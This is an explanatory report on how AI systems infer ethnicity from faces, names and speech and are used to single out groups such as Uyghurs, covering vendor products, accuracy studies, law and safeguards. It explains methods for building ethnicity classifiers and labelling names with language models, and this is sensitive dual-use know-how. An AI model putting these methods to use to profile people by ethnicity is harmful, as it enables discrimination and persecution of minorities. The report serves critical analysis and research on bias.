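# Preventing AI systems from being used to select people by ethnicity

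## How an AI system comes to select people by ethnicity

Ethnic selection by AI means using software to guess people's ethnic group from their face, name, voice or records, and then treating them differently because of the guess. The best-documented cases come from China, where several large companies have built software that labels faces as Uyghur. The Uyghurs are a largely Muslim Turkic people living mainly in the north-western region of Xinjiang. Attempts to prevent this include changes to the software, refusals by AI models, controls on sale and legal bans.

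Take a city whose police connect street cameras to a software platform and switch on an alert for one ethnic group. When someone whom the software labels as Uyghur walks past, the platform sends the police a report. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, describes this function in Heart of City, a policing platform from the Chinese camera maker Dahua, whose own documents promise "real-time Uyghur warnings". Conor Healy works for IPVM, an American research and media organisation that covers the surveillance industry, and wrote the report as expert evidence for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. The warning depends on five steps:

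1. Data captured. A camera records a face. In other systems the raw material is a name on a form or a voice on a line.
2. Features computed. Software finds the face in the picture, levels and scales it, and turns it into numbers that describe its appearance.
3. Ethnicity inferred. A classifier, which is a model trained on faces that people have already labelled, converts the numbers into a label, often with a degree of confidence. One Chinese standard for police video databases asks for a score from 0 to 100. The result is an inferred ethnicity, whether or not the person would accept it.
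4. Selection rule applied. A setting turns the label into an instruction, here to notify the police.
5. Action taken. An officer stops, questions or detains the person, or adds the sighting to a file.

The third step takes a lot of data and work. Healy calls ethnicity detection and face recognition "distinct technologies", though vendors often market the first as an extension of the second, and estimates that a Uyghur detector needs thousands of labelled Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of work. The fourth step takes very little effort, and the customer often controls it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021), a consumer-facing Dahua platform offered some users a "race" filter beside those for age, gender, beards and masks. These users could apply it to stored footage or use it to focus future recording. The head of an Australian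 security company found the filter while looking through footage to help the police with a criminal case.

A general product can therefore become a persecutory one without new research if it already contains the label. If it doesn't, somebody has to pay for the third step, which is an obstacle for a small buyer. It is harder to say how often customers have used the option. The newspaper found it unclear whether anyone had deployed Dahua's features, and the company had earlier denied selling products with an ethnicity-focused function. Suppliers also point to the division of labour with their customers. Huawei told IPVM, for *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), that it supplied only general-purpose products for the test in which a "Uyghur alert" had passed. That defence is weak when the label names a single persecuted group.

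### The forms a selection rule takes

An alert applies to people as they pass, and it can target only part of an ethnic group. Dahua's documents also mention a warning for "non-local Uighurs", which combines the ethnic label with where a person comes from. A search filter works on recorded footage. In a 2019 patent filing, SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, gave the example of searching for a middle-aged Uyghur man with a beard and sunglasses.

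A watchlist lets police keep tracking people beyond a single sighting. Another Dahua document includes "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" among the categories of people whom police can track. Healy writes that outsiders do not know the criteria, although reports suggest that a full beard, owning knives or going to a mosque can be enough.

Risk scores are harder to inspect because no setting has to mention the ethnic group. The system combines many facts about a person into one number, and the rule acts on that number. Ethnicity can be one of the inputs, or it can enter through a proxy, a feature such as a postcode that correlates with ethnicity. PBS Frontline's *How China's Government Is Using AI on Its Uighur Muslim Population* covers a system in Xinjiang that, according to the Chinese government, predicts who is prone to "terrorism" and detects who needs "reeducation".

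AI systems can be used to exclude people by ethnicity without police involvement. The Chinese company Alibaba sold a content moderation service, Cloud Shield, that could recognise Uyghur faces in online pictures and videos and flag the material for review or removal. The person shown might never learn why the material was removed.

### Identification, categorisation and unequal error

People debating face recognition in public tend to confuse three things: identifying a person, sorting a person into a group, and making more mistakes about one group than another.

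The European Union's AI Act distinguishes biometric identification from biometric categorisation. *Recital 17* describes identification as establishing a person's identity by comparing their biometric data, such as a facial image, with stored data. The European Commission gives the example of a stadium operator who, after an incident, checks faces from the cameras against a database to find the offenders. *Recital 16* describes categorisation as assigning people to categories based on their biometric data, and its examples include religion, language and membership of a national minority.

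Identification works only on people whose faces are already in a database, while categorisation works on anyone, including a traveller on a first visit to the city. A ban on identifying people in public would therefore not stop ethnic alerts. The two also work well together, since the alert picks out a face and identification then names the person. Megvii, another Chinese face recognition company, noted in a 2019 patent application that its ethnicity classifier could connect directly to the face recognition systems that the police had already built.

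A system with a legitimate purpose can still make more errors for some ethnic groups than for others. For instance, a face recognition system might match innocent people from one minority to wanted suspects more often than it does other innocent people. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) cites several audits of commercial and research systems that found statistically significant gaps in performance between groups. Higher accuracy fixes this problem, and developers can narrow the gaps with more representative training data and better testing.

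Greater accuracy can make deliberate selection by ethnicity more harmful. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a set of cameras, 1,000 of them Uyghur, and that the classifier is right 70 per cent of the time for both Uyghurs and everyone else. It flags 700 Uyghurs and 29,700 other people, so only about one alert in 43 is correct and the police can hardly use the alerts to decide whom to stop. At 99 per cent accuracy, it flags 990 Uyghurs and 990 other people. Half of all alerts are then correct, and the number of Uyghurs who pass unnoticed falls from 300 to 10.

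Poor accuracy does not protect people from these systems, because an authority may not care about it. Unpublished draft guidelines from the Chinese government in 2017 required Uyghur detection to be only 70 per cent accurate, IPVM reports. The figure suggests that officials would have accepted many wrong alerts.

The two problems share the third step of the chain, which makes them hard to separate in practice. Anyone who wants to measure error by ethnic group first needs ethnic labels. IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* reports that the integration guide of NtechLab, a Russian face recognition company, included a "race" feature. The company replied that the function helped to "avoid bias" and had never reached a customer. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance, because the same labels can also be used to select people by ethnicity. Khan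 and Fu trained race classifiers on four face datasets that researchers use to test systems for fairness, and the classifiers reproduced the dataset's own labels for between 81 and 93 per cent of the faces held back for testing.

### What the label measures

Ethnicity is a social category. People belong to an ethnic group through some mixture of descent, language, religion, custom and recognition by others, and no physical feature determines which group someone belongs to. Appearance correlates with ancestry, which is why classifiers work as well as they do. But populations have mixed repeatedly, and even the broad groups that people call races overlap substantially in their genes.

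A classifier therefore predicts labels that people chose from a list that people made. Developer software from the Chinese surveillance company Tiandy offered four results under "race": yellow, black, white and "the Uyghurs". A 2018 patent application from Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a system with two labels, Han and Uyghur, which would have to label a Kazakh passer-by as one or the other.

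Khan and Fu tested how far such labels depend on who assigned them. They used four datasets with roughly the same categories (Black, White, East Asian and South Asian). Annotators of such datasets mostly assign the category by looking at the picture, without asking the person. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each dataset, so that each learned its own annotators' habits, and then ran all four on the same faces. They measured agreement between the classifiers with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

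The score was 0.96 for photographs of Koreans and 0.94 for Icelanders, but only 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Balochi, a people of Iran, Pakistan and Afghanistan. The samples were small (34 Korean faces and 27 Balochi), so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the spread is very wide. The annotators of different datasets apparently followed different rules, and a lack of training data does not seem to explain the spread. When Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third, classifiers from the same dataset generally agreed more than classifiers trained on different full datasets did.

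A vendor's accuracy figure usually measures how often the system agrees with annotators, not how often its labels match the way people describe themselves. Most systems will give the same label to someone who looks the way annotators expect members of a group to look. For other people, the label and whether the police visit them may depend on which product the city bought.

### Discrimination and persecution

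An ethnic selection rule can be discriminatory without amounting to persecution, which has a much higher legal threshold. McDougall's *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* sets out the threshold for discrimination. Under this 1965 UN treaty, treating people differently because of their race, colour, descent or ethnic or national origin is racial discrimination if it has the "purpose or effect" of impairing anyone's equal enjoyment of their rights, even if nobody intended that effect. The treaty also protects people who are merely perceived as members of a group, which would cover someone a classifier has mislabelled.

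The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (2021), defines persecution as deliberately and severely depriving people of their basic rights, in breach of international law, because of the group they belong to. To count as a crime against humanity, persecution must also be connected to another crime or inhumane act listed in the Statute, and form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians under the policy of a state or organisation. "Attack" here means a course of conduct, which need not be military.

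Judges have defined persecution in more detail, mostly at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose rulings the Case Matrix Network collects. In the Kupreškić case, they required a "gross or blatant denial" of a fundamental right and held that legality under national law is no defence, since the Nazis had passed many of their discriminatory measures as statutes. Courts weigh such measures together. After the Second World War, courts had treated acts such as denying Jews bank accounts, schooling or jobs as persecution, so a system that only excludes people from services could in principle contribute to it.

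The tribunal held in Krnojelac that the accused must consciously intend to discriminate, and that awareness of a discriminatory result is not enough. A written selection rule that names an ethnic group would be strong evidence of that intent, but it would not prove severity, which depends on the fifth step. A race filter in a shop's camera software may be unlawful discrimination. The same filter is more serious in Xinjiang, where Human Rights Watch described mass arbitrary detention, forced indoctrination and restrictions on movement in a 2019 report indexed by the AI Incident Database.

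The law is less settled on whether people whom a system labels wrongly can be victims of persecution. The Case Matrix Network reproduces conflicting rulings. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted that a person mistaken for a member of the targeted group can be a victim, but the highest chamber of the Khmer Rouge tribunal in Cambodia held that the victim must actually belong to the group. If a classifier mislabels thousands of people, this disagreement could affect many of the victims.

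### Where each safeguard acts

Supply controls act before the chain begins, by denying a buyer the cameras, chips or software. They can restrict trade in only one direction. When the United States put Dahua on its export blacklist in 2019, the company could no longer buy American products, but American businesses could still buy its cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times.

A developer can try to strip traces of ethnicity from the computed features (the second step) or delete the ethnicity label from the product's output (the third). Deleting the label does not change the images or the features. Alibaba took this approach, telling Reuters that it had "eliminated any ethnic tag", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Alibaba Facial Recognition Tech Picks Out Uyghur Minorities*.

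An AI model can refuse at the third or fourth step, by declining to name a person's ethnicity or to sort people by it. Such refusals are less predictable than a deleted setting. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two commercial image models to make faces look like those of people of a given race and sexual orientation. Both often complied, and OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes accepted the identical request. This result is stronger evidence about the consistency of refusals than about ethnic selection, because editing a face is a different task from labelling one, and the same models mostly refused to judge from a photograph who was gay.

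Different laws apply at different steps. A ban on biometric categorisation applies to the third step but does not cover a rule based on postcodes. Rules against racial profiling, in which police rely on race or origin to choose whom to investigate, apply to the fourth and fifth steps. The UN convention also applies to those steps, and its test of "purpose or effect" can cover a proxy as well as an explicit label. The criminal law of persecution applies at the fifth step, usually after people have already lost their liberty or suffered worse harm.

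## Inferring ethnicity from faces and video

An operator who wants ethnic labels for faces can train a dedicated classifier, add a small classifier to an existing face recognition system, or ask a general AI model. The choice depends largely on how many labelled faces the operator has. A dedicated classifier needs thousands, an add-on can work with fewer, and a general model may need none.

### Three ways to label a face

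Developers train a dedicated classifier, typically a neural network, on labelled faces. The network gives each image a probability for every group on a fixed list, and training adjusts the network until the labelled group usually gets the highest probability. *Deep Architectures for Face Attributes* (2016) describes a classifier for nine groups, trained on 197,000 celebrity pictures. Its labels came from EthniCelebs, a website that covers more than 15,000 people. To add a group to the list, developers have to collect more faces and train the classifier again.

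An add-on reuses a network already trained to recognise individuals. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) explains that such a network turns each face into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The system decides whether two images show the same person by measuring the distance between their embeddings.

Faces that people would assign to the same ethnic group tend to have similar embeddings, even though nobody trains these networks to recognise ethnicity. This happens because some of the features that distinguish individuals, such as the shape of the eyes and nose, also correlate with ancestry. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, measured this in AI-generated portraits using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly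 the same direction. For one image generator, portraits labelled Black were on average 0.11 more similar to each other than to portraits in other groups. Some of that gap may arise because the generator draws one group's faces too much alike.

The added classifier can be as simple as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Datta and colleagues used this design to estimate apparent gender so that they could balance their dataset. They trained one small layer on top of a general-purpose image model and left the model's own parameters unchanged. The same approach can work on stored templates without the original photographs.

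A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. To audit image generators for racial bias, a legitimate use, Mucher and colleagues sent about 45,000 portraits to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to put each into one of five categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Someone with a different purpose could name different groups in the question. The answers may be poor for groups that were rare in the model's training data, and some models refuse such requests.

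General models can also supply labels for other systems. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) selected a million image crops for each of seven race or ethnicity categories, had three models label them, and trusted a label when all three models agreed with the picture's caption. Healy estimated that a Uyghur detector takes thousands of hours of work, but that was before general models were common. It probably takes less work now, at least for groups that these models already recognise.

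### From attribute menus to free-text search

Until recently, someone searching camera footage for a type of person had to choose from a menu of attributes that the manufacturer had set in advance. IPVM found a product page for a camera made by the Chinese company Hikvision that listed sex, ethnicity ("such as Uyghurs, Han"), skin colour, glasses, masks, caps and beards. Outsiders can read such a menu and object to an entry, and Hikvision deleted the page soon after IPVM asked about it.

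Free-text search lets users type a description instead of choosing from a menu. It usually relies on a model trained on captioned pictures to turn images and phrases into comparable embeddings, so that the embedding of a picture lies close to the embedding of a phrase that describes it. The software computes embeddings for the camera footage and ranks the footage by how closely it matches the user's description. NVIDIA's *How to Perform Multi-Parameter Visual Search Queries Across City Camera Feeds* explains how to combine this with conventional data about objects, times and places, so that one query can cover a whole city's cameras.

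Suppliers already sell tools that search video by typed description. Hikvision says its search methods progressed from drawing a box around an area, to finding an object with one click, to typing a description. It launched a video recorder with typed search in June 2025 (Hikvision, 2025). In the United States, Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* lets police search for people by description, and the company gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example. It also has configurable alerts and can search cameras that other agencies share.

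A search box can let users select people by ethnicity even if the tool has no ethnicity feature. Users can search for any visible trait they can describe, including skin colour, a headscarf or a skullcap. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used the Flock tool at least hundreds of times to look for particular people, and that some searches mentioned the target's race. Including race in a suspect's description is different from searching for everyone of that race, but the search box accepts both. Suppliers can block some words. For example, according to Genetec's *About natural language search in Security Center SaaS*, that product does not support terms about culture or religion.

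Users can also search by appearance and behaviour together. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a system that intelligence officers use to look for people who have changed clothes several times in a day, or for two men handing over a bag. The cost of human watchers used to limit this kind of surveillance. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) notes that nobody wants to pay officers to stand watch where almost nothing happens. Software can monitor such places and record what people wear and whom they are with.

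The tools still have technical limits. Irisity's *Free Text Search*, a manual for another video product, warns users against negation, because a query such as "person not sitting" gives wrong results. The standard version searches only recordings, and live video needs a separate type of query. Genetec's product can show the 500 most relevant results, but a ranked list can have top results even when nobody in the footage fits the description. Anyone who treats the first page of results as a list of group members will include some people who were only the closest match.

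### What the labels record

Researchers often measure ethnicity inference with FairFace, a public dataset of face photographs spread evenly over seven groups: Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino Hispanic, Middle Eastern, Southeast Asian and White. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) points out that FairFace's labels record annotators' perceptions, as do the labels in the datasets that Khan and Fu compared.

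The groups are also very broad. Han Chinese, Japanese and Korean people would normally all count as East Asian, so a classifier with a perfect score might be unable to tell a Han face from a Korean one. FairFace has no category for Uyghurs, Kurds or Roma.

A modest score on FairFace also does not rule out finer distinctions. *Do They All Look the Same?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained networks separated Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces with 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 39 per cent for human participants and 33 per cent for guessing. The labels were nationalities, and the features that differed between the groups included fringes, smiling and bushy eyebrows. Part of the accuracy may therefore come from fashion and how people pose for photographs, which would help less with footage from a street camera.

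*Can you tell where in India I am from?* (2017) notes that many Indians can tell from other Indians' faces which region or even state they are from, but cannot describe the features they use. The only way to find out whether a system can pick out a particular group is to test it on members of that group and of neighbouring groups, with images like those the cameras produce.

### Measured accuracy

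Classifiers do best with a few broad groups. *DeepEthnic* (2019) reviews older systems that correctly classified 93 to 97 per cent of faces as African, Asian or Caucasian. Accuracy fell sharply when the groups were Asian, Hispanic and Indian.

The same pattern appears with FairFace, a free classifier trained on the dataset of the same name. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that it is about 90 per cent accurate on a standard set of portraits when researchers merge its seven groups into four. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) cites a reported accuracy on the tool's own benchmark of 93.7 per cent for White faces and 75.4 per cent for non-White faces. The same paper gives DeepFace, another widely used tool, an accuracy of 68 per cent on the FairFace benchmark.

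General models did worse when researchers first tested them systematically. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models in January 2025 on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces. The questions covered 14 tasks, including race estimation. One question showed three faces and asked which belonged to people of the same race. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

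| | Race estimation | All 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B (best on race) | 67.8% | 56.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.8% | 56.96% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 50.50% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B (best general model overall) | 61.0% | 57.86% |

The overall figures also cover tasks such as counting crowds and detecting deepfakes, so they are a poor guide to ethnicity inference. GPT-4o's race score is also a poor guide to its ability, because the model often declined to answer and the benchmark counted refusals as mistakes.

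Narayan and colleagues also gave three general models the output of specialised systems as text. This raised the models' scores by 4 to 30 percentage points on other face tasks they had been weak at, such as recognising expressions. They did not try this with race, but the same method should work there, because a general model that can call a dedicated ethnicity classifier does not have to be good at classifying faces itself.

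These scores are out of date, since the models date from 2024 or earlier. In September 2026, Atabuzzaman and Thomas published newer tests on about 2,000 FairFace images, balanced by race and gender. The best model, InternVL2.5-8B, agreed with the annotators on 69.3 per cent of faces, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 68.4 per cent. Random guessing among the seven groups would give 14 per cent. Both are small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures probably understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

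The errors were systematic. Two of the models tested labelled between 73 and 84 per cent of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. Ambiguous labels explain some of this, but Atabuzzaman and Thomas argue that they cannot explain all of it. They compared two models with the same image-processing component and training procedure but different language models. One labelled most Latino Hispanic and Southeast Asian faces as East Asian, while the other tended to label them as Indian or White.

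Several models also relied on the background. Accuracy rose when the image showed more of the scene around the face, by 14 percentage points for one model. A street camera records every passerby against the same background, so this gain would largely disappear.

Mucher and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of two members of their team on 300 of the portraits they had generated. Agreement between the two people was 0.786 on the kappa scale, where 1 is complete agreement, and agreement between Gemini and the people averaged 0.715. Gemini agreed with the people almost as much as they agreed with each other, which suggests that its labels were close to the limit of what this kind of test can measure. The main exception was the Hispanic category, where agreement among all three was only 0.463. The portraits were also unusually easy to label, with a plain background and a face looking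 straight at the camera.

### Why wrong alerts protect nobody

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the group is, as well as on the system's accuracy. Suppose one million people pass a set of cameras, and 10,000 of them belong to the group the operator is looking for. The system flags 90 per cent of the group's members and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
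|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Other people | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 alerts, or about 15 per cent, are correct. The system classifies almost 95 per cent of passers-by correctly, but its small error rate produces many false alerts because it applies to a very large number of outsiders.

Despite its errors, the system still flags nine in ten members of the targeted ethnic group. It also wrongly flags 49,500 other people, who may face the same questioning, search or detention.

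The system is also useful to the operator. Officers who stopped people at random would find one member of the group in every hundred stops, compared with about 15 if they stopped only people the system flagged. If officers make a second check, such as looking at the picture or asking for an identity card, they need to check only 58,500 people out of a million, and those include most of the people the authority wants.

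Changing the threshold for an alert changes the mix of errors. The classifier in *Deep Architectures for Face Attributes* had a catch rate of 72 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. Its developers chose this setting to avoid false labels. With the same million passers-by, those rates would give about 7,200 correct alerts and 10,200 false ones, so about 41 per cent of alerts would be correct. The system would miss 2,800 of the group's 10,000 members. These rates were measured on celebrity photographs and would probably be worse on street footage.

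Where the group makes up a large share of the population, most alerts are correct even with a mediocre system. If half of the million passers-by were members, the original rates of 90 and 5 per cent would give 450,000 correct alerts and 25,000 false ones, so about 95 per cent of alerts would be correct. The same software can therefore seem to its operator to fail in a city where the group is a small minority and to work well in the group's home region.

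### The charge of pseudoscience

Many critics regard inferring sensitive traits from faces as pseudoscience. Datta and colleagues trace it to physiognomy, the reading of character or worth from faces. In the nineteenth century Cesare Lombroso, the founder of criminal anthropology, claimed that particular kinds of criminal had recognisable features. Under the Nazis, state classification schemes assigned people to races by skull dimensions, nose shape and eye colour.

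Critics cited by Datta and colleagues argue that such classifiers often detect how people present themselves, which varies with culture, rather than biology. The fringes and smiles in the study of Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces fit that argument. They are a good reason to doubt that a classifier measures ancestry, but they do not show that its labels are useless for finding members of a group. The networks in that study were right more than twice as often as random guessing. If a system relies on beards, headscarves or hairstyles, people can avoid its alerts only by giving up visible parts of their culture.

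The charge is strongest against inferring character from ethnicity. Labeling someone "Uyghur" is a guess about group membership, which can be right or wrong. Dahua's category of "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" also implies something about the person's intentions, and a face is no evidence of those.

Even pseudoscience can serve persecution, however. Datta and colleagues draw this lesson from the Nazi case, in which institutions applied weak correlations on a large scale to exclude people and commit violence against them. Officials who measured noses did not need a valid theory of race, because the state enforced their decisions.

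Opponents of ethnic selection take a risk if they argue mainly that the software does not work, because a vendor can promise a better model and may well deliver one. The argument still matters to some buyers. A police force that has to justify each stop in court has reason to care that 85 per cent of its alerts are wrong, while an authority that can detain people without giving reasons has much less reason to.

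## Inferring ethnicity from names, speech and DNA

An authority that holds a register of names can look for members of an ethnic group without cameras. Voter rolls, land records and customer databases contain names, often with addresses, and software can label millions of entries by ethnicity in one run. Using speech or DNA takes more effort because somebody has to collect a sample from each person.

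### Surnames and addresses

In the United States, researchers and regulators who lack data on race usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts from the racial breakdown of people with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(group | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(place | group) is the share of the group's members who live in that place. The software multiplies these two shares for each group, then rescales the products so they add up to 1.

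Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and 60 per cent of people with a certain surname belong to A and 40 per cent to B. Someone with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in every 1,000 members of A and four in every 1,000 members of B.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Share of the group living there | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 27% |
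| B | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.0016 | 73% |

The surname on its own favours A, but the address reverses the result.

An exact calculation would use P(place | group, surname), because people with different surnames may live in different places even within one group. BISG leaves the surname out of that term by assuming that surname and place are independent among members of the same group. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) states this assumption formally. It is often untrue of broad categories. "Asian", for example, covers people of Vietnamese and of Indian descent, who have different surnames and may live in different towns. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) cites work by Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman showing that this dependence between surname and place biases the estimates for minorities.

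BISG can also misclassify people where the assumption holds. In a neighbourhood where almost everyone is White, the address raises the estimated probability that any resident is White. Dasanaike found that BISG gave the wrong race for about 40 per cent of Black voters in the poorest areas of North Carolina and more than 65 per cent in the richest.

Few countries have the data that BISG needs. Even the US Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns only for surnames that appear at least 100 times, and only for a few broad categories. Nobody can use BISG to look for Kurds or Shia Muslims without a comparable surname table that covers them. Until recently, the lack of such tables gave groups like these some accidental protection.

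The method has legitimate uses. Chasalow and colleagues mention enforcing fair-lending law and studying health disparities and voter turnout. If a lender's files omit race, investigators need to estimate it to find out whether the lender turns away Black applicants more often.

Researchers can do that work without labeling any individual, because BISG produces probabilities that they can average over a whole population. In Florida, assigning every voter to the most probable race overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points. A rule that selects people by ethnicity, however, has to turn each probability into a decision about one person.

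### Asking a language model about names

Noah Dasanaike, a doctoral student at Harvard, tested whether general language models could infer race from names without a surname table. In his January 2026 paper, he gave six models each person's full name and county and had them choose a racial category from a list. The names came from the voter files of Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race when they register. The models' answers were therefore checked against self-reported race, whereas most face datasets use annotators' guesses. Each state's sample had 10,000 records, 2,500 each for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters.

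Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, was right for 83.8 per cent of the Florida voters, compared with 68.2 per cent for BISG. In North Carolina the figures were 83.5 and 68.9 per cent.

The comparison favoured the language model in two ways. The balanced sample gave Black and Asian voters, for whom BISG is less accurate, more weight than they have in the population. Gemini was also given full names, while BISG used only surnames. When Dasanaike withheld first names, Gemini's score in Florida fell to 76.0 per cent. Withholding the county instead lowered the score by just one percentage point.

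In October, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) added a fairer baseline, a version of BISG that also uses first and middle names. The table shows the share of Florida voters in each group that each method classified correctly. All three methods were also given the voter's county.

| | BISG, surname only | BISG, full name | Gemini 3 Flash, full name |
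|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Black | 48.8% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| All | 68.2% | 78.0% | 83.8% |

The fairer baseline cuts Gemini's lead from almost 16 points to about 6, and the remaining lead comes from Black and Asian voters. This corrects a known bias for researchers who measure discrimination, but it would equally help anyone who wants to find Black or Asian people in a list.

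The October paper also compares 35 models on 2,000 voters from each of four southern states. At their lowest reasoning settings, 30 of the models beat the surname-only version of BISG in every state, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the full-name version in all four. General ability was a poor guide to performance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in every state, and GPT-5.4 mini, when set to reason at length, labelled 91 per cent of a balanced sample as White.

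Some of the models might have memorised voter files from the internet. Dasanaike tested this with files from Alabama and South Carolina, which those states never post publicly, and the models kept their advantage over BISG. Accuracy also held for invented names that appear in no voter file. Memorisation therefore cannot explain much of the result.

### Sects, castes and nationalities

Lebanon's voter file records each person's religious sect, which is closely tied to politics and family. In Dasanaike's January test, Gemini inferred the correct sect for 64.3 per cent of 3,500 names in Arabic script, 500 from each of seven sects.

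| Sect | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 97.4% |
| Shia | 86.4% |
| Maronite | 77.0% |
| Sunni | 76.8% |
| Druze | 55.2% |
| Roman Orthodox | 45.2% |
| Roman Catholic | 12.2% |

Armenian names are very distinctive, and many Shia names include religious markers such as Hussein or Ali. Roman Catholics seem to share their names with other Christians, and Gemini did worse on them than random guessing among seven sects. The October paper reports a higher overall score of 66.5 per cent. Its lowest score is 34.2 per cent for Greek Catholics, who are apparently the same sect as the Roman Catholics, with the name translated differently.

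The Indian tests show how much inferring ethnicity from names depends on local naming customs. Some parliamentary seats are open only to members of the Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged Dalit communities) or the Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous Adivasi communities), so the correct label for each member is known from the seat they hold. Gemini assigned 129 of 130 members of parliament to the correct group, but it may have recognised some of them because they are public figures.

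Dasanaike then ran a test with less prominent people and four categories: the two above, "other backward classes" and everyone else. Gemini was right 74.0 per cent of the time for land records from the state of Bihar and 57.0 per cent of the time for village council heads in Rajasthan. The October figures are almost the same, at 75.3 and 57.7 per cent.

In Bihar, where surnames such as Paswan often reveal caste, Gemini correctly labelled 97.3 per cent of Scheduled Caste landowners. They were the easiest group to identify there, and also the most exposed to caste discrimination. In Rajasthan, Gemini correctly labelled 48.0 per cent of Scheduled Caste council heads. Each test had only 300 names, 75 per category, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

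For six countries, Dasanaike compared the group shares that the models inferred with census figures. Gemini put Armenia's Yezidi minority at 1.0 per cent of the population, compared with 1.2 per cent in the census. Gemini put Costa Rica's Indigenous people, who often have Spanish names, at only 0.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent in the census. Such totals are weaker evidence than checks on individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The samples were also small (500 to 1,000 names per country), so the Yezidi estimate rests on ten people at most.

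Names can reveal nationality too. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) had a language model recall famous people with the same or a similar name and then vote on their nationalities. This gave the right answer among 99 nationalities 81.7 per cent of the time. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) found that when language models chose the wrong country, they tended to choose one in the right region.

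Some errors will remain however good the models become, because a surname such as Lee is common in Korea, China and English-speaking countries, and people keep or change their names when they migrate or marry. When Chasalow and colleagues asked a language model for a list of Asian surnames, the list included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

### What language models change

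Earlier classifiers needed thousands of names with known ethnicity for every country and every set of groups. Language models don't need this labelled data because their training text already mentions many people by name alongside their religion, caste or origin. The user can also choose any categories, and the Lebanese results show that the names need not be in Latin script. The need for labelled names once protected small or uncounted groups, but these groups are now much easier to identify, at least where their names are distinctive.

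This is an advance for social scientists. France bars the collection of racial and ethnic data, and Turkey avoids it for political reasons. In such countries, researchers have had little data to show whether a minority is under-represented in parliament or pays more for credit. But a state can no longer assume that its records don't reveal ethnicity just because they don't list it.

Dasanaike also trained small open-weight models on about 1,200 names that Gemini had labelled. In Florida, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 7.3 to 75.7 per cent, about level with BISG's 76.2 per cent on the same task, and the next size up reached 79.7 per cent. The method worked less well in Lebanon, where the best small model reached 65.0 per cent and Gemini 75.5 per cent. These test sets had only 200 to 300 names, so differences of a few points mean little.

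The small models run on consumer hardware at almost no cost. This protects privacy in honest research, since the names never leave the researcher's computer. It also means no company can see how someone uses the model, and a refusal by Gemini would not affect anyone who already has a trained copy. Dasanaike has released the small models for American racial categories.

### Germany's dialect software

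Governments have used automated inference from speech mainly to check where migrants come from. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) introduced dialect software in 2017. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research links the decision to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 and to the case of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian.

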